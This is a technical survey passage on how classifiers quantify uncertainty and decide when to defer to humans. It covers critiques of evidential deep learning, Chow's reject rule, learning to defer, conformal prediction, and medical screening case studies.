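Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, proposed a way to train a network to report how little evidence it has. An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax layer, which exponentiates each class's score and divides by the total to get probabilities that add up to 1. Adding 5 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the softmax layer discards the overall level of the scores. Evidential deep learning replaces the softmax layer with one, such as ReLU, that can't produce negative numbers. It treats each output as evidence e_k for class k and uses e_k in place of the count n_k. If a ten-class network outputs 40 for one class and 0 for the others, then s = 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2.

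The training data contain the correct class of each case but no correct amount of evidence. The network has to learn the amount indirectly, from the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let p_k = α_k/s. Sensoy and colleagues use the squared error between y and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. It works out as

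L = Σ_k [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(s + 1)].

The first term is the error of the average prediction and the second is the spread around it. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one is "yes". With no evidence, the loss is 0.5 + 0.167 = 0.67. Evidence of 18 for "yes" lowers it to about 0.01, and evidence of 18 for "no" raises it to 1.81, so the network gets a lower loss by reporting no evidence than by reporting evidence for the wrong class.

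Sensoy and colleagues found that this was not enough. A large circular stroke in a handwritten digit suggests a zero, but some sixes contain one too. If the training data include few such sixes, the network may minimise its total loss while still assigning a lot of evidence for "zero" to all of them. The researchers wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for any image that the network can't classify correctly, so they added a regulariser, a penalty that pulls the output towards "I do not know". To calculate it, they remove the evidence for the correct class and measure how far the remaining Dirichlet distribution is from the uniform one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. They raise the penalty's weight, λ, from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data so that the network does not settle on "I do not know"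 too early.

There were two reasons to expect this design to report low evidence far from the training data. Evidence comes from patterns that the network has learned to associate with a class, and an unfamiliar image should contain few of them. Kaplan and colleagues add that conflicting evidence occurs where training data are sparse, so the penalty should train the network to recognise such regions. Neither reason is a proof. Sensoy and colleagues prove three propositions, but these concern cases with a known correct class, and none covers an input unlike the training data. Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network follows a single linear formula, so its evidence could just as well grow there as fall to zero.

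The first experiments were encouraging. When the researchers rotated a handwritten 1 by 60 to 100 degrees, an ordinary network labelled it a 2 with high probability. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees. After training on digits, the evidential network spread its probabilities more evenly on images of letters than dropout, an ensemble or several Bayesian networks did. It also did best on this measure when trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on the other five. Its accuracy on the classes it was trained on was 83%, against 76% for an ordinary network.

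For these comparisons, Sensoy and colleagues scored every method by the entropy of its class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. This was fair to the other methods, which don't produce evidence counts. But entropy is the same for evidence counts of (9, 9) and (0, 0), so the experiments could not show whether the network can distinguish an ambiguous case from a novel one.

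### What the loss leaves out

Part of the answer follows from the formulas. If outcomes in a region of the feature space split evenly between the two classes, and the network outputs the same evidence e for both, the error term is 0.5 for any e and the spread term is 0.5/(2e + 3). More evidence therefore always lowers the loss when there is no penalty. Adding the penalty at full weight moves the lowest loss to e ≈ 0.12, where the uncertainty is 0.89. In a region where every outcome is "yes", the loss keeps falling as the evidence for "yes" grows, and the uncertainty approaches 0.

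Both results are the same for ten training cases in the region and for ten million. Each training case contributes one error term, one spread term and one penalty, so doubling the data doubles all three and leaves the balance between them unchanged. An evenly split region with plenty of data should have an uncertainty close to 0, but the original loss is lowest at a value that a reader would take for near-total ignorance. Conflict occurs where data are sparse, as Kaplan and colleagues say, but also wherever classes overlap. Actual figures will differ because a real network can't fit every region separately and training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum, but they still won't be counts of similar cases.

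Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) made the first general argument of this kind in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. They require, at a minimum, that the reported uncertainty fall as the data grow and vanish with unlimited data. They argue that the averaged loss leads to complete certainty regardless of the number of cases, and that adding a penalty only makes the result depend on λ. The loss compares one prediction with one label, which can show that the predicted probability was too high or too low but not how unsure the network should have been, because that depends on how much data it had.

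Their simulation of a fair coin shows how much λ matters. They measured the spread of the best opinion on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to just under 10 (complete ignorance). After 100 tosses, the spread was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 6.5 with λ = 0.1 and 9.7 with λ = 10. But for every λ of 0.1 or more, it fell as the tosses accumulated. With λ = 1, for example, it fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. The spread depends almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole data set and not to every toss. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the reported uncertainty is arbitrary, but not that it stays the same as data accumulate.

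The proofs also contain a mistake, according to Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* Bengs and colleagues set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to 0, when it is minus infinity. This undermines the claim that a small penalty produces complete certainty, but Shen and colleagues reach much the same conclusion by another route. They show that several popular versions of evidential deep learning, which use a logarithmic loss and penalise the whole distribution, all train the network towards one fixed target. If η_k is the true probability of class k for the case at hand, the target is

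α_k = 1 + η_k/λ.

The target for the total evidence is therefore 1/λ for every familiar case. Suppose a developer with a two-class problem sets λ to 1/18. A case that is certainly "yes" has a target of (18, 0), and an evenly split one has a target of (9, 9). These targets match the opinions in the table above, but the 18 comes from the developer's setting and would be the same whether the training data held three similar cases or three million.

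Shen and colleagues then trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes. With more data, accuracy on held-out images rose, but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The reported aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the data, varied with λ.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the uncertainty that evidential networks report with how much an ordinary network's predictions change when it is retrained on fresh data. They used one feature x, with training cases between 0 and 0.5 and a true probability that varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They drew 100 training sets, trained a network on each, and recorded the spread of the predictions at every x from 0 to 1. Evidential networks without a penalty reported far too little uncertainty. With the penalty, the reported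 range widened but still did not match the measured spread, especially above x = 0.5, where there were no training data. None of the values of λ they tried, from 0.001 to 0.5, removed the mismatch.

Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an uncertainty budget, a total that training fixes across all the training cases. They don't regard the spread across repeated training runs as the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty. That spread also has a weakness, since a hundred networks could all extrapolate in the same wrong way, but it does shrink as data accumulate.

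### Why it still detects unfamiliar cases

Evidential networks can still be good at spotting unfamiliar images, because detection requires only that unfamiliar images get less evidence than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues point out that an established type of detector trains a network in nearly the same way, raising the total of its exponentiated scores for familiar images and lowering it for unfamiliar ones. In their tests on CIFAR-10, detection improved as they reduced λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. This raises the target for familiar images from 10 units of evidence to 10,000, which makes sense for a detector but not for a count of similar cases.

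Some researchers accept the criticism but still use the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, concedes that in theory the training does not produce the right shape of distribution. It argues that the output is still a useful stand-in for uncertainty, provided that a penalty and stopping training early keep the network from becoming too certain. This seems reasonable where software uses the number to rank items, but a decision aid would mislead a doctor if it displayed "uncertainty 0.1" as if that stood for 18 similar patients. A developer could instead rank a case's total evidence against that of held-out cases, as with a distance, and report how unusual it is.

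### Repairs

Many repairs adjust the loss or the starting assumption. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) review several in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. R-EDL replaces the fixed K in u = K/s with a number that the developer can tune. I-EDL adds a term that limits the growth of evidence. RED encourages evidence for correctly classified cases, because a network can get stuck at zero evidence and stop learning from them. Liu and colleagues fit all of these into one Bayesian scheme that treats the evidence as a "pseudo-count" computed by the network from the input. They accept that the uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data and conclude that it measures something else, which they call distributional uncertainty. This relabels the uncertainty more than it answers the criticism, because a doctor still can't learn how many cases there were from a pseudo-count that does not depend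 on that number.

Their own version adjusts both the starting assumption and λ during training. After training on CIFAR-10, it scored 92.6% at telling familiar images from photographs of house numbers, compared with 85.0% for R-EDL and 79.1% for the original method (100% would be perfect). R-EDL did better when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 other classes, scoring 87.7% to the new version's 85.4%. The new version's scores varied by five or six points between runs, so neither difference between it and R-EDL is reliable.

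Other fixes bring the training data back into the calculation. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2024) attribute the original method's limited success at detection to its inability to reflect distance from the training data. Their method estimates how densely training cases lie around the new case in feature space and combines this density with the network's output at prediction time. An earlier design, the posterior network, computes the evidence for each class by multiplying the number of training cases in that class by their estimated density at the new case. This is very close in form to what Kaplan and colleagues asked for. But Shen and colleagues found that it had no clear advantage over simpler evidential networks in their tests, and that its density models may work poorly even with a moderate number of features. Both methods also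 depend on a feature space that keeps unlike cases apart.

Shen and colleagues propose a different fix. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This gives the reported uncertainty a definite meaning: it estimates how much the answer would change with different training data. In their tests, it fell as the amount of training data grew, and the method was among the best at detecting wrong answers and images unlike the training data. The developer has to train all the other networks first, which removes part of the appeal of evidential networks, but the finished system still needs only one network.

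### Ensembles, dropout and Gaussian processes

A developer can also skip the last step and use the separate networks directly. An ensemble is a set of networks, often about five, that differ in their random starting values or in their training data. If three networks each give a probability of 0.5, their outputs all indicate that the case is ambiguous. If they give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the spread indicates epistemic uncertainty. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as training and running one.

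Ensembles respond only indirectly to distance from the training data. More data should bring the networks into agreement on familiar cases, but nothing in their training makes them disagree on remote ones. Shen and colleagues state this as an assumption behind their own repair. Logistic curves of different steepness, for example, nearly agree far beyond the training range, so an ensemble of them would report hardly any doubt there. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue more generally that such methods miss errors that all the models share. The missing epistemic uncertainty then appears as aleatoric uncertainty, so a novel case looks ambiguous.

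Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, usually to prevent overfitting. If the developer leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same case many times, the spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. This requires only one round of training but many runs per case, and it has the same weakness far from the training data. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a confidence measure from dropout scored only 51% at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, against 79% for the same kind of measure from the original evidential network.

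Dropout can do well on familiar data. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, tested whether the spread of a method's predictions matches their actual error. Dropout and a similar method that switches off connections instead of units did best on CIFAR-10. Hoarau also proved that if the match is perfect, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction. Such a spread would give a doctor no reason to change her estimate of the odds, but it could help her decide whether to look for more information.

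Gaussian processes respond to distance by design, at least in their usual form. They predict the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of training cases, weighted by a similarity function that the developer chooses. A common choice makes similarity fall with distance d as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly it falls. With a single training case, no noise and a starting variance of 1, the variance of the prediction is

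1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

The variance is 0 at the training case, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.9999 at 3ℓ, so a remote case has almost all of the starting uncertainty. When the outcome is a number and the developer has fixed the settings, the variance depends on where the training cases lie and not on their outcomes. A region with many training cases therefore gets low epistemic uncertainty even if their outcomes conflict, as Kaplan and colleagues wanted for their ambiguous case. Yes-or-no outcomes require an approximation, which separates epistemic uncertainty from conflict between outcomes less cleanly.

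Fitting an exact Gaussian process requires solving a system of equations with one row per training case, so ten times as many cases take about a thousand times as much computation. Approximations reduce this, and developers of image classifiers often apply the Gaussian process to a network's features instead of to the pixels. The Gaussian process then can't detect differences between images that those features don't preserve.

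## When should the system decline to decide?

Someone has to choose a cut-off before a distance or an uncertainty score can determine which cases a system should answer. The right cut-off depends on the consequences of a wrong answer and on what happens to the cases the system declines.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who published it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let C_e be the cost of a wrong answer, C_r the cost of having a person review a case, and e the probability that the system's answer is wrong. A right answer costs nothing, and for now the reviewer is always right. Answering then costs e × C_e on average and declining costs C_r, so the system should decline when

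e > C_r/C_e.

If an error is ten times as bad as a review, the system should decline to decide whenever the chance of an error is above 10%.

With two classes, the rule tells the system to decline when the probability falls in a middle band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review that costs 0.2 times as much as an error. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the system only needs to determine which side of each cut-off a case is on. If a review costs at least half as much as an error, the band disappears, because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

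In medicine, missing a disease and raising a false alarm are rarely equally harmful. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a rule that allows for this. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and declines if that loss exceeds the loss from a review. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 50, a false alarm 5 and a review 1. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 50p for answering "healthy" and 5(1 − p) for answering "sick". The system should therefore answer "healthy" only if p is below 2% and "sick" only if p is above 80%, which a single confidence cut-off for both answers would not achieve.

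A hospital may find it hard to express a missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time in the same unit. It could instead set a maximum error rate for the answered cases and have the system answer as many as possible, or set the share of cases to answer and have the system minimise errors. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's with a different cut-off, except that cases exactly at the cut-off may need a coin toss.

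### Why the rule fails for novel cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, mainly for cases where the classes overlap, from novelty rejection, for cases too unlike the training data. Chow's rule suits ambiguous cases, because the outcomes of similar training cases give a reasonable estimate of e. A novel case has no similar training cases to estimate e from, and the model's own estimate can be badly wrong. Under Chow's rule, the logistic model that was almost certain at x = 10, far outside its training range, would answer that case at any realistic penalty for an error.

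*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. This can help when a model is consistently too confident about one class, but developers can't tune a cut-off for a kind of case they have never seen.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, show that a confidence cut-off can go badly wrong when a class was missing from the training data. Suppose a model was trained only on diseases A and B. One patient has a 60% chance of having A and a 40% chance of having B. Another has a 9% chance of having A, a 1% chance of having B, and a 90% chance of having a disease that was not in the training data. The model can only divide the probability between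 A and B, so even if it does this perfectly, it gives the first patient a 60% chance of A and the second a 90% chance. With a cut-off of 80%, it declines to decide on the first patient and diagnoses the second with A. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that in some situations no confidence cut-off reproduces the best decisions.

The best rule, they found, adds a second term. Let r be the density of foreign cases at a given point divided by the density of familiar ones. The system should decline when

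a·e + b·r > c,

where e is the chance of an error if the case is a familiar one, and the weights a, b and c depend on the costs and on how common foreign cases are. With a = 0.8 and b = c = 0.1, a case with r = 0 calls for declining if e is above 12.5%. At r = 0.5 the limit falls to 6.25%, and once r exceeds 1 the system should decline however confident it is.

Computing r is difficult because it requires knowing what foreign cases look like. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two ways around this. One replaces r with an existing detection score computed from familiar data alone. The other estimates r from an unlabelled mix of familiar and foreign cases, which a hospital might collect once the system is running.

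For a decision aid, two separate cut-offs may be better than one cut-off on a sum, even if they are slightly less efficient, because the system can then report which one a case failed. A separate novelty filter can also be added to a model already in use. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes a health-care system whose filter measures how densely the training data surround a case and withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

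### What deferral saves

Declining is worthwhile only if the person who takes over does better than the system. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 800 are familiar and 200 are novel. The system is wrong on 4% of the familiar cases and 30% of the novel ones. As before, an error counts as a loss of 10 and a review as a loss of 1.

| Who handles the 200 novel cases | Errors on familiar cases | Errors on novel cases | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
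|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 32 | 60 | 0 | 920 |
| People who err on 10% | 32 | 20 | 200 | 720 |
| People who err on 20% | 32 | 40 | 200 | 920 |

In the last row, people make a third fewer errors than the machine on novel cases, but their reviews cost as much as the errors they prevent, so deferring to them has no net benefit.

The break-even point follows from adding the reviewer's errors to Chow's rule. If the reviewer errs with probability h, declining costs C_r + h × C_e, and the system should decline when

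e > h + C_r/C_e.

With h = 10%, the cut-off is 20%, and the machine's 30% error rate on novel cases is above it. With h = 20%, the cut-off is 30%, equal to that error rate.

Developers can learn the 30% error rate only by collecting novel cases with known outcomes, because it can't be taken from the model's own confidence. If the model's average confidence on the novel cases is 98%, the expected loss from answering each one appears to be 0.2, when it is actually 3. Developers also need the reviewers' error rate on the same cases, because a doctor who is excellent on ordinary patients may not be much better than the machine on very unusual ones.

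The example also treats the machine's answer as final, but a person using a decision aid can overrule it, so the aid does harm only when it misleads them. That can happen easily. In an online experiment with 108 people (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023, *Know What Not To Know*), participants labelled 69% of ambiguous phrases correctly when a simulated aid abstained, and 42% when it suggested wrong labels.

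### Error and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. To see how much lower coverage would reduce errors, developers sort held-out cases by confidence, drop the least confident ones step by step, and plot the error rate among the cases that remain. The error rate should fall as coverage falls. If it stays level, declining the least confident cases is no better than declining cases at random.

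In the example, the machine's error rate is 9.2% at full coverage. Declining the 200 novel cases reduces coverage to 80% and the error rate to 4%. But if the system instead declined the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores, and the model was very confident about all the novel cases, it would decline only familiar ones. Even if these included all 32 familiar cases the model would get wrong, the 60 errors on novel cases would remain, and the error rate among the 800 answered cases would be 7.5%. If the score ranked familiar cases no better than chance, the error rate would be 10.5%, which is higher than at full coverage.

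A curve drawn only from familiar cases could not show this, so Hendrickx and colleagues want the test data to include examples of every kind of case the system should decline. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes a separate test on images unlike those in the training data, where an ideal system would have a coverage of zero.

Researchers often reduce the curve of error rate against coverage to the area under it. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the average error rate when someone picks the coverage at random. A hospital would choose its coverage deliberately, so the error rate at that coverage is more informative, along with the error rate of whoever handles the remaining cases. A system that answers only 10% of cases, all correctly, has an error rate of zero at that coverage but saves little work.

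Developers also use held-out cases to set the cut-off. Ruggieri and Pugnana explain that, for a coverage of 80%, developers take the confidence value that 20% of the held-out cases fall below.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule compares the machine's chance of error with a fixed cost. Learning to defer compares it with the chance that a particular person gets this case wrong. Let m(x) be the machine's chance of error on case x and h(x) the person's. The system defers when

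m(x) > h(x) + C_r/C_e.

With a cost ratio of 0.1, a case where the machine errs 30% of the time should go to a doctor who errs 5% of the time, but not to one who errs 25% of the time. An X-ray that is too blurred for the machine may also be too blurred for the radiologist, in which case referring it only adds the cost of the review. The person may also have information the machine lacks, such as another test result, which is a good reason to defer a case that the machine scores as evenly split.

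Developers can train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier's training focuses on the cases it will have to answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite theoretical work showing that a model trained to answer every case may be a poor choice for a system that defers some of them. Developers can't retrain the human expert in the same way, and they usually have the expert's answers for only a small sample of cases.

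*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) adds an estimate of diagnostic uncertainty to the learning-to-defer method. To reach an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines the share of sick patients found with the share of positive diagnoses that are right) for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the new algorithm deferred 36% of patients to doctors, while ordinary learning to defer deferred 69%. The study compared algorithms, and fewer deferrals would help a clinic only if its doctors perform as the calculation assumes.

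Novel cases are a problem here too, because the system learns h(x) from past cases just as it learns m(x). If neither the machine nor the doctor has handled anything similar, both estimates are guesses. Learning to defer also assumes that the experts stay the same. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour and limits on availability among the topics outside its analysis. Researchers have started to study both problems. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts whose performance changes, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers experts with too many cases.

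### Prediction sets

A system that is unsure between two diagnoses can also report both. Conformal prediction builds sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

The simplest version needs a classifier and some held-out cases with known outcomes. The developer scores each held-out case as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The developer then sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and sets q to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new case, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

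With 99 held-out cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of 0.15 or more. For a patient with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three diseases, the set contains the first two. For a patient with a probability of 0.97 for one disease, it contains only that disease.

The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as the p-value for distances. If the new case comes from the same population as the held-out ones, its score has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest of the 100, in which case the set contains the correct class. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, though a bad classifier will produce large sets.

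The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. Sets for common diseases could contain the right answer 95% of the time, and those for a rare disease only 50%. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) develops the use of these sets to decide when to decline. The obvious rule is to answer only when the set contains a single class, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to the cases the system answers. If 50 of 100 sets contain a single class and all ten misses fall among them, the error rate on the answered cases is 20%.

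The guarantee no longer holds when the population changes. Suppose a developer uses familiar cases to build prediction sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. In use, a fifth of the cases are novel, and only 60% of their sets contain the right answer. The overall figure drops to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, and the sets don't show which patients are affected. If the network assigns a high probability to one class, as it often does for novel cases, the set will contain only that class and look reassuring. Prediction sets express ambiguity well, but a system that relies on them still needs a separate check for novelty.

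### A psychosis model with an "unsure" category

van Opstal, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor*, built a model that predicts whether patients with a first episode of psychosis will be in remission after four or ten weeks of treatment. The data came from a trial of antipsychotic drugs in 14 European countries and Israel. The model runs with dropout switched on to estimate its uncertainty, then combines this with the predicted probability to assign one of seven categories, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission". High uncertainty pulls a prediction towards the middle, so a predicted probability of 100% can end up anywhere between 60% and 100%.

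The researchers computed accuracy at four levels of caution in each of six scenarios, which differ in how far ahead the model predicts and how many weeks of data it has. The table gives the median accuracy across the six scenarios and the accuracy in the weakest one, where the model predicts the outcome at ten weeks from data collected before treatment.

| Predictions that the clinician ignores | Coverage (median) | Accuracy (median) | Coverage (weakest) | Accuracy (weakest) |
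|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 61% | 100% | 52% |
| "Unsure" | 90% | 67% | 91% | 56% |
| "Unsure" and the two categories next to it | 48% | 86% | 57% | 73% |
| All except the two "definite" categories | 16% | 95% | 21% | 90% |

Accuracy rises steeply as the model makes predictions for fewer patients, so the categories separate easier patients from harder ones. But no clinician used the model. The researchers removed the uncertain predictions from stored trial data and counted how many of the remaining ones were right. They did not measure how psychiatrists would have done with the patients whose predictions were removed.

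Other figures in the study make the result less impressive. Of the 371 patients who completed the first four weeks, 250 went into remission, so predicting remission for everyone would have been right 67% of the time. Using only data from before treatment, the model was right 65% of the time when it made a prediction for every patient. At the third level in the table, that version made predictions for 48% of patients and was right for 86% of them. This implies that its predictions for the 52% it declined would have been right less than half the time, so it would have been of no use to the psychiatrist for most patients.

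The ten-week scenarios included only 72 patients. The accuracies in the table come from tests in which the training data could include other patients from the same hospitals. When the researchers held out whole hospitals, the model was usually somewhat worse at separating patients who recovered from those who did not, so the figures would probably be lower at a new hospital. All patients started on the drug amisulpride, and van Opstal and colleagues limit the model to people who take it. Clinicians would have to enforce that limit themselves, because the study did not test whether "unsure" results become more common for patients on other drugs.

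### Deferral in breast screening

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a much larger test of deferral. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center used 41,469 mammograms from a screening programme in Utrecht, where two radiologists read each one. Their system estimates the probability of cancer in the most suspicious region and how uncertain that estimate is. When the uncertainty is low, the system alone decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images as usual. The researchers chose the cut-offs using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

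The system was certain in 38% of the examinations. The combined strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and called back 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for the radiologists alone. The system's AUROC, which measures how well it separates women with cancer from those without, was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not. In one case, the system was certain but would have missed a cancer that the radiologists had found in a 52-year-old woman, an early form visible as small calcifications.

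Radiologists had read all these mammograms between 2003 and 2018 without the system, and the researchers reused their decisions for the deferred examinations. This is better than inventing a human error rate, but it assumes that radiologists would read the uncertain images equally well if they saw only those and knew it. Verboom calls for further research, ideally a trial that follows radiologists as they work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* collected data from 12 German sites where radiologists used AI in routine screening, but it tested a different system and can't confirm the Dutch rule.

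### Unequal abstention across groups

In the Dutch study, the system was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Such patterns are common because predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups with few members in the training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstaining can then widen existing disparities.

Whether unequal abstention harms anyone depends on what happens to the declined cases. If the system declines to assess a mammogram and two radiologists read it instead, the woman gets the usual standard of care. But a job applicant whose file goes to the bottom of a pile may get a decision late or, as Ruggieri and Pugnana point out, never.

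Declining uncertain cases may also harm the people whose cases the system does answer. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed that it can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups, and can even lower accuracy in the group where it was already lowest. This happens when a model is confidently wrong about that group. For example, a model might learn to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. It will then confidently call some patients with an untreated collapsed lung healthy. If it is right about 70 of 100 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, but only 20 of the 40 it is most confident about, a cut-off that keeps those 40 lowers its accuracy for this group from 70% to 50%.

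Developers should therefore report coverage and error separately for each group. Using different cut-offs to equalise coverage may not be an improvement, since the system would have to answer cases from the smaller group that it handles badly. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) suggests declining only if the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers. This avoids penalising small groups for their size, but a group with very little data can't provide such evidence. Its members would get an answer because the system knows so little about them, which seems backwards for a medical decision aid. More training data from smaller groups would reduce both errors and referrals.

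Deferral can also replace a model's bias with a person's, which is the subject of *Too Much of the Same* (2026). If reviewers make more errors with patients from one group, sending them more of those patients' cases may not help.

### Drifting thresholds and overloaded reviewers

A cut-off may not stay right after the developers set it. In the earlier example, suppose the hospital takes over another clinic and the share of novel cases doubles to 40%. A fixed cut-off on distance now sends 400 of every 1,000 cases to reviewers instead of 200. If the hospital keeps coverage at 80%, reviewers still get 200 cases, but the machine answers the other 200 novel cases. If reviewers err on 10% of their cases, the total cost is 1,040 with a fixed cut-off and 1,240 with fixed coverage. The hospital has to decide in advance whether to accept more review work or more errors.

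A change in the share of declined cases is an early warning that the hospital can detect without outcome data. But a stable share does not prove that the system is still accurate, because confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, as with the cloudy satellite images. The hospital should therefore also have people check a random sample of the answered cases. It should set new cut-offs after a software update too, since a confidence of 0.9 may not mean the same in the new version.

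Staff shortages limit how many cases a system can refer to people. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. When staff capacity is the bottleneck, *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends capping the share of declined cases rather than assigning a penalty to each one. The system should refer the cases where a person is expected to improve most on its decision, which are not always those with the most uncertain predictions.

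If reviewers in the example can handle only 120 of the 200 novel cases and the machine answers the other 80, the cost rises from 720 to 800, which is still lower than with no deferral. Making reviewers rush through all 200 could be worse. When they err on 10% of cases, each review prevents an average of 0.2 errors, and the review itself costs half as much as those errors would. If haste raises their error rate to 20%, the total cost is 920, the same as with no deferral.

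## How can the system show where its doubt comes from?

A reviewer who takes over a declined case can work faster if the system also shows where its doubt comes from. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a commander who has to send medical supplies through a divided city. Route A crosses one faction's territory, Route C crosses the other's, and Route B follows the border and passes a market. A neural network classifies pictures from a camera at the market as normal or violent. The commander also knows how many people visit each faction's civic centre.

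A Bayesian network combines these observations. It is a diagram with arrows showing which variables affect others and a table of probabilities for each variable. In the story, each faction's attitude to the commander's side affects attendance at its centre and the safety of the route through its territory. The two attitudes together affect what happens at the market, which affects the safety of Route B. In a subjective Bayesian network, every entry in these tables is an opinion computed from counts, so an entry based on few past cases has high uncertainty. The entries in the commander's network come from 100 days of records.

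To assess a route, an algorithm passes messages between neighbouring variables, each containing a probability and an amount of evidence. An approximation gives the mean P and the variance σ² of each result, and the equivalent amount of evidence follows as

s = P(1 − P)/σ² − 1.

The uncertainty is 2/s, as for any opinion about two outcomes. At the time, the method worked only for two-valued variables in networks with at most one path between any two variables. The table shows the results for a day with normal attendance at both centres.

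| Camera output | Route A: belief in safety | Route A: uncertainty | Route B: belief in safety | Route B: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly normal | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Clearly violent | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Unable to classify | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

On the day of the transport, the neural network can't classify the scene at the market. A clear answer would move the belief that Route B is safe from 0.79 up to 0.91 or down to 0.02, and a report of violence would also make Route A look worse. The system therefore points to the camera, and the commander's team looks at the footage. It shows people dancing in step, which the network's training data did not include. Experts explain that two local tribes perform this dance before they attack a common enemy, so the commander adds heavy armed ground and air support.

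If the camera had clearly shown violence, watching the footage would not have helped, because the doubt would have come from the records rather than the camera. The uncertainty about Route B would have been 0.48, which corresponds to evidence from only about two days. Under the probabilities the researchers chose for their city, violence at the market on a day with normal attendance at both centres happens about once in 470 days, so the 100 days of records probably include no such day.

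The story is invented, and it assumes the most important step here, which is isolating the observations that cause the uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues list a method for doing this as future work, and other researchers have since proposed several.

### Features that add the most uncertainty

One kind of explanation divides the total uncertainty among the features of a case. Reconstruction error can be divided this way because it is already a sum with one term per feature. Wang and colleagues weight these terms in their version, egRUE, because a poorly reconstructed feature that hardly affects the answer is little reason to doubt that answer.

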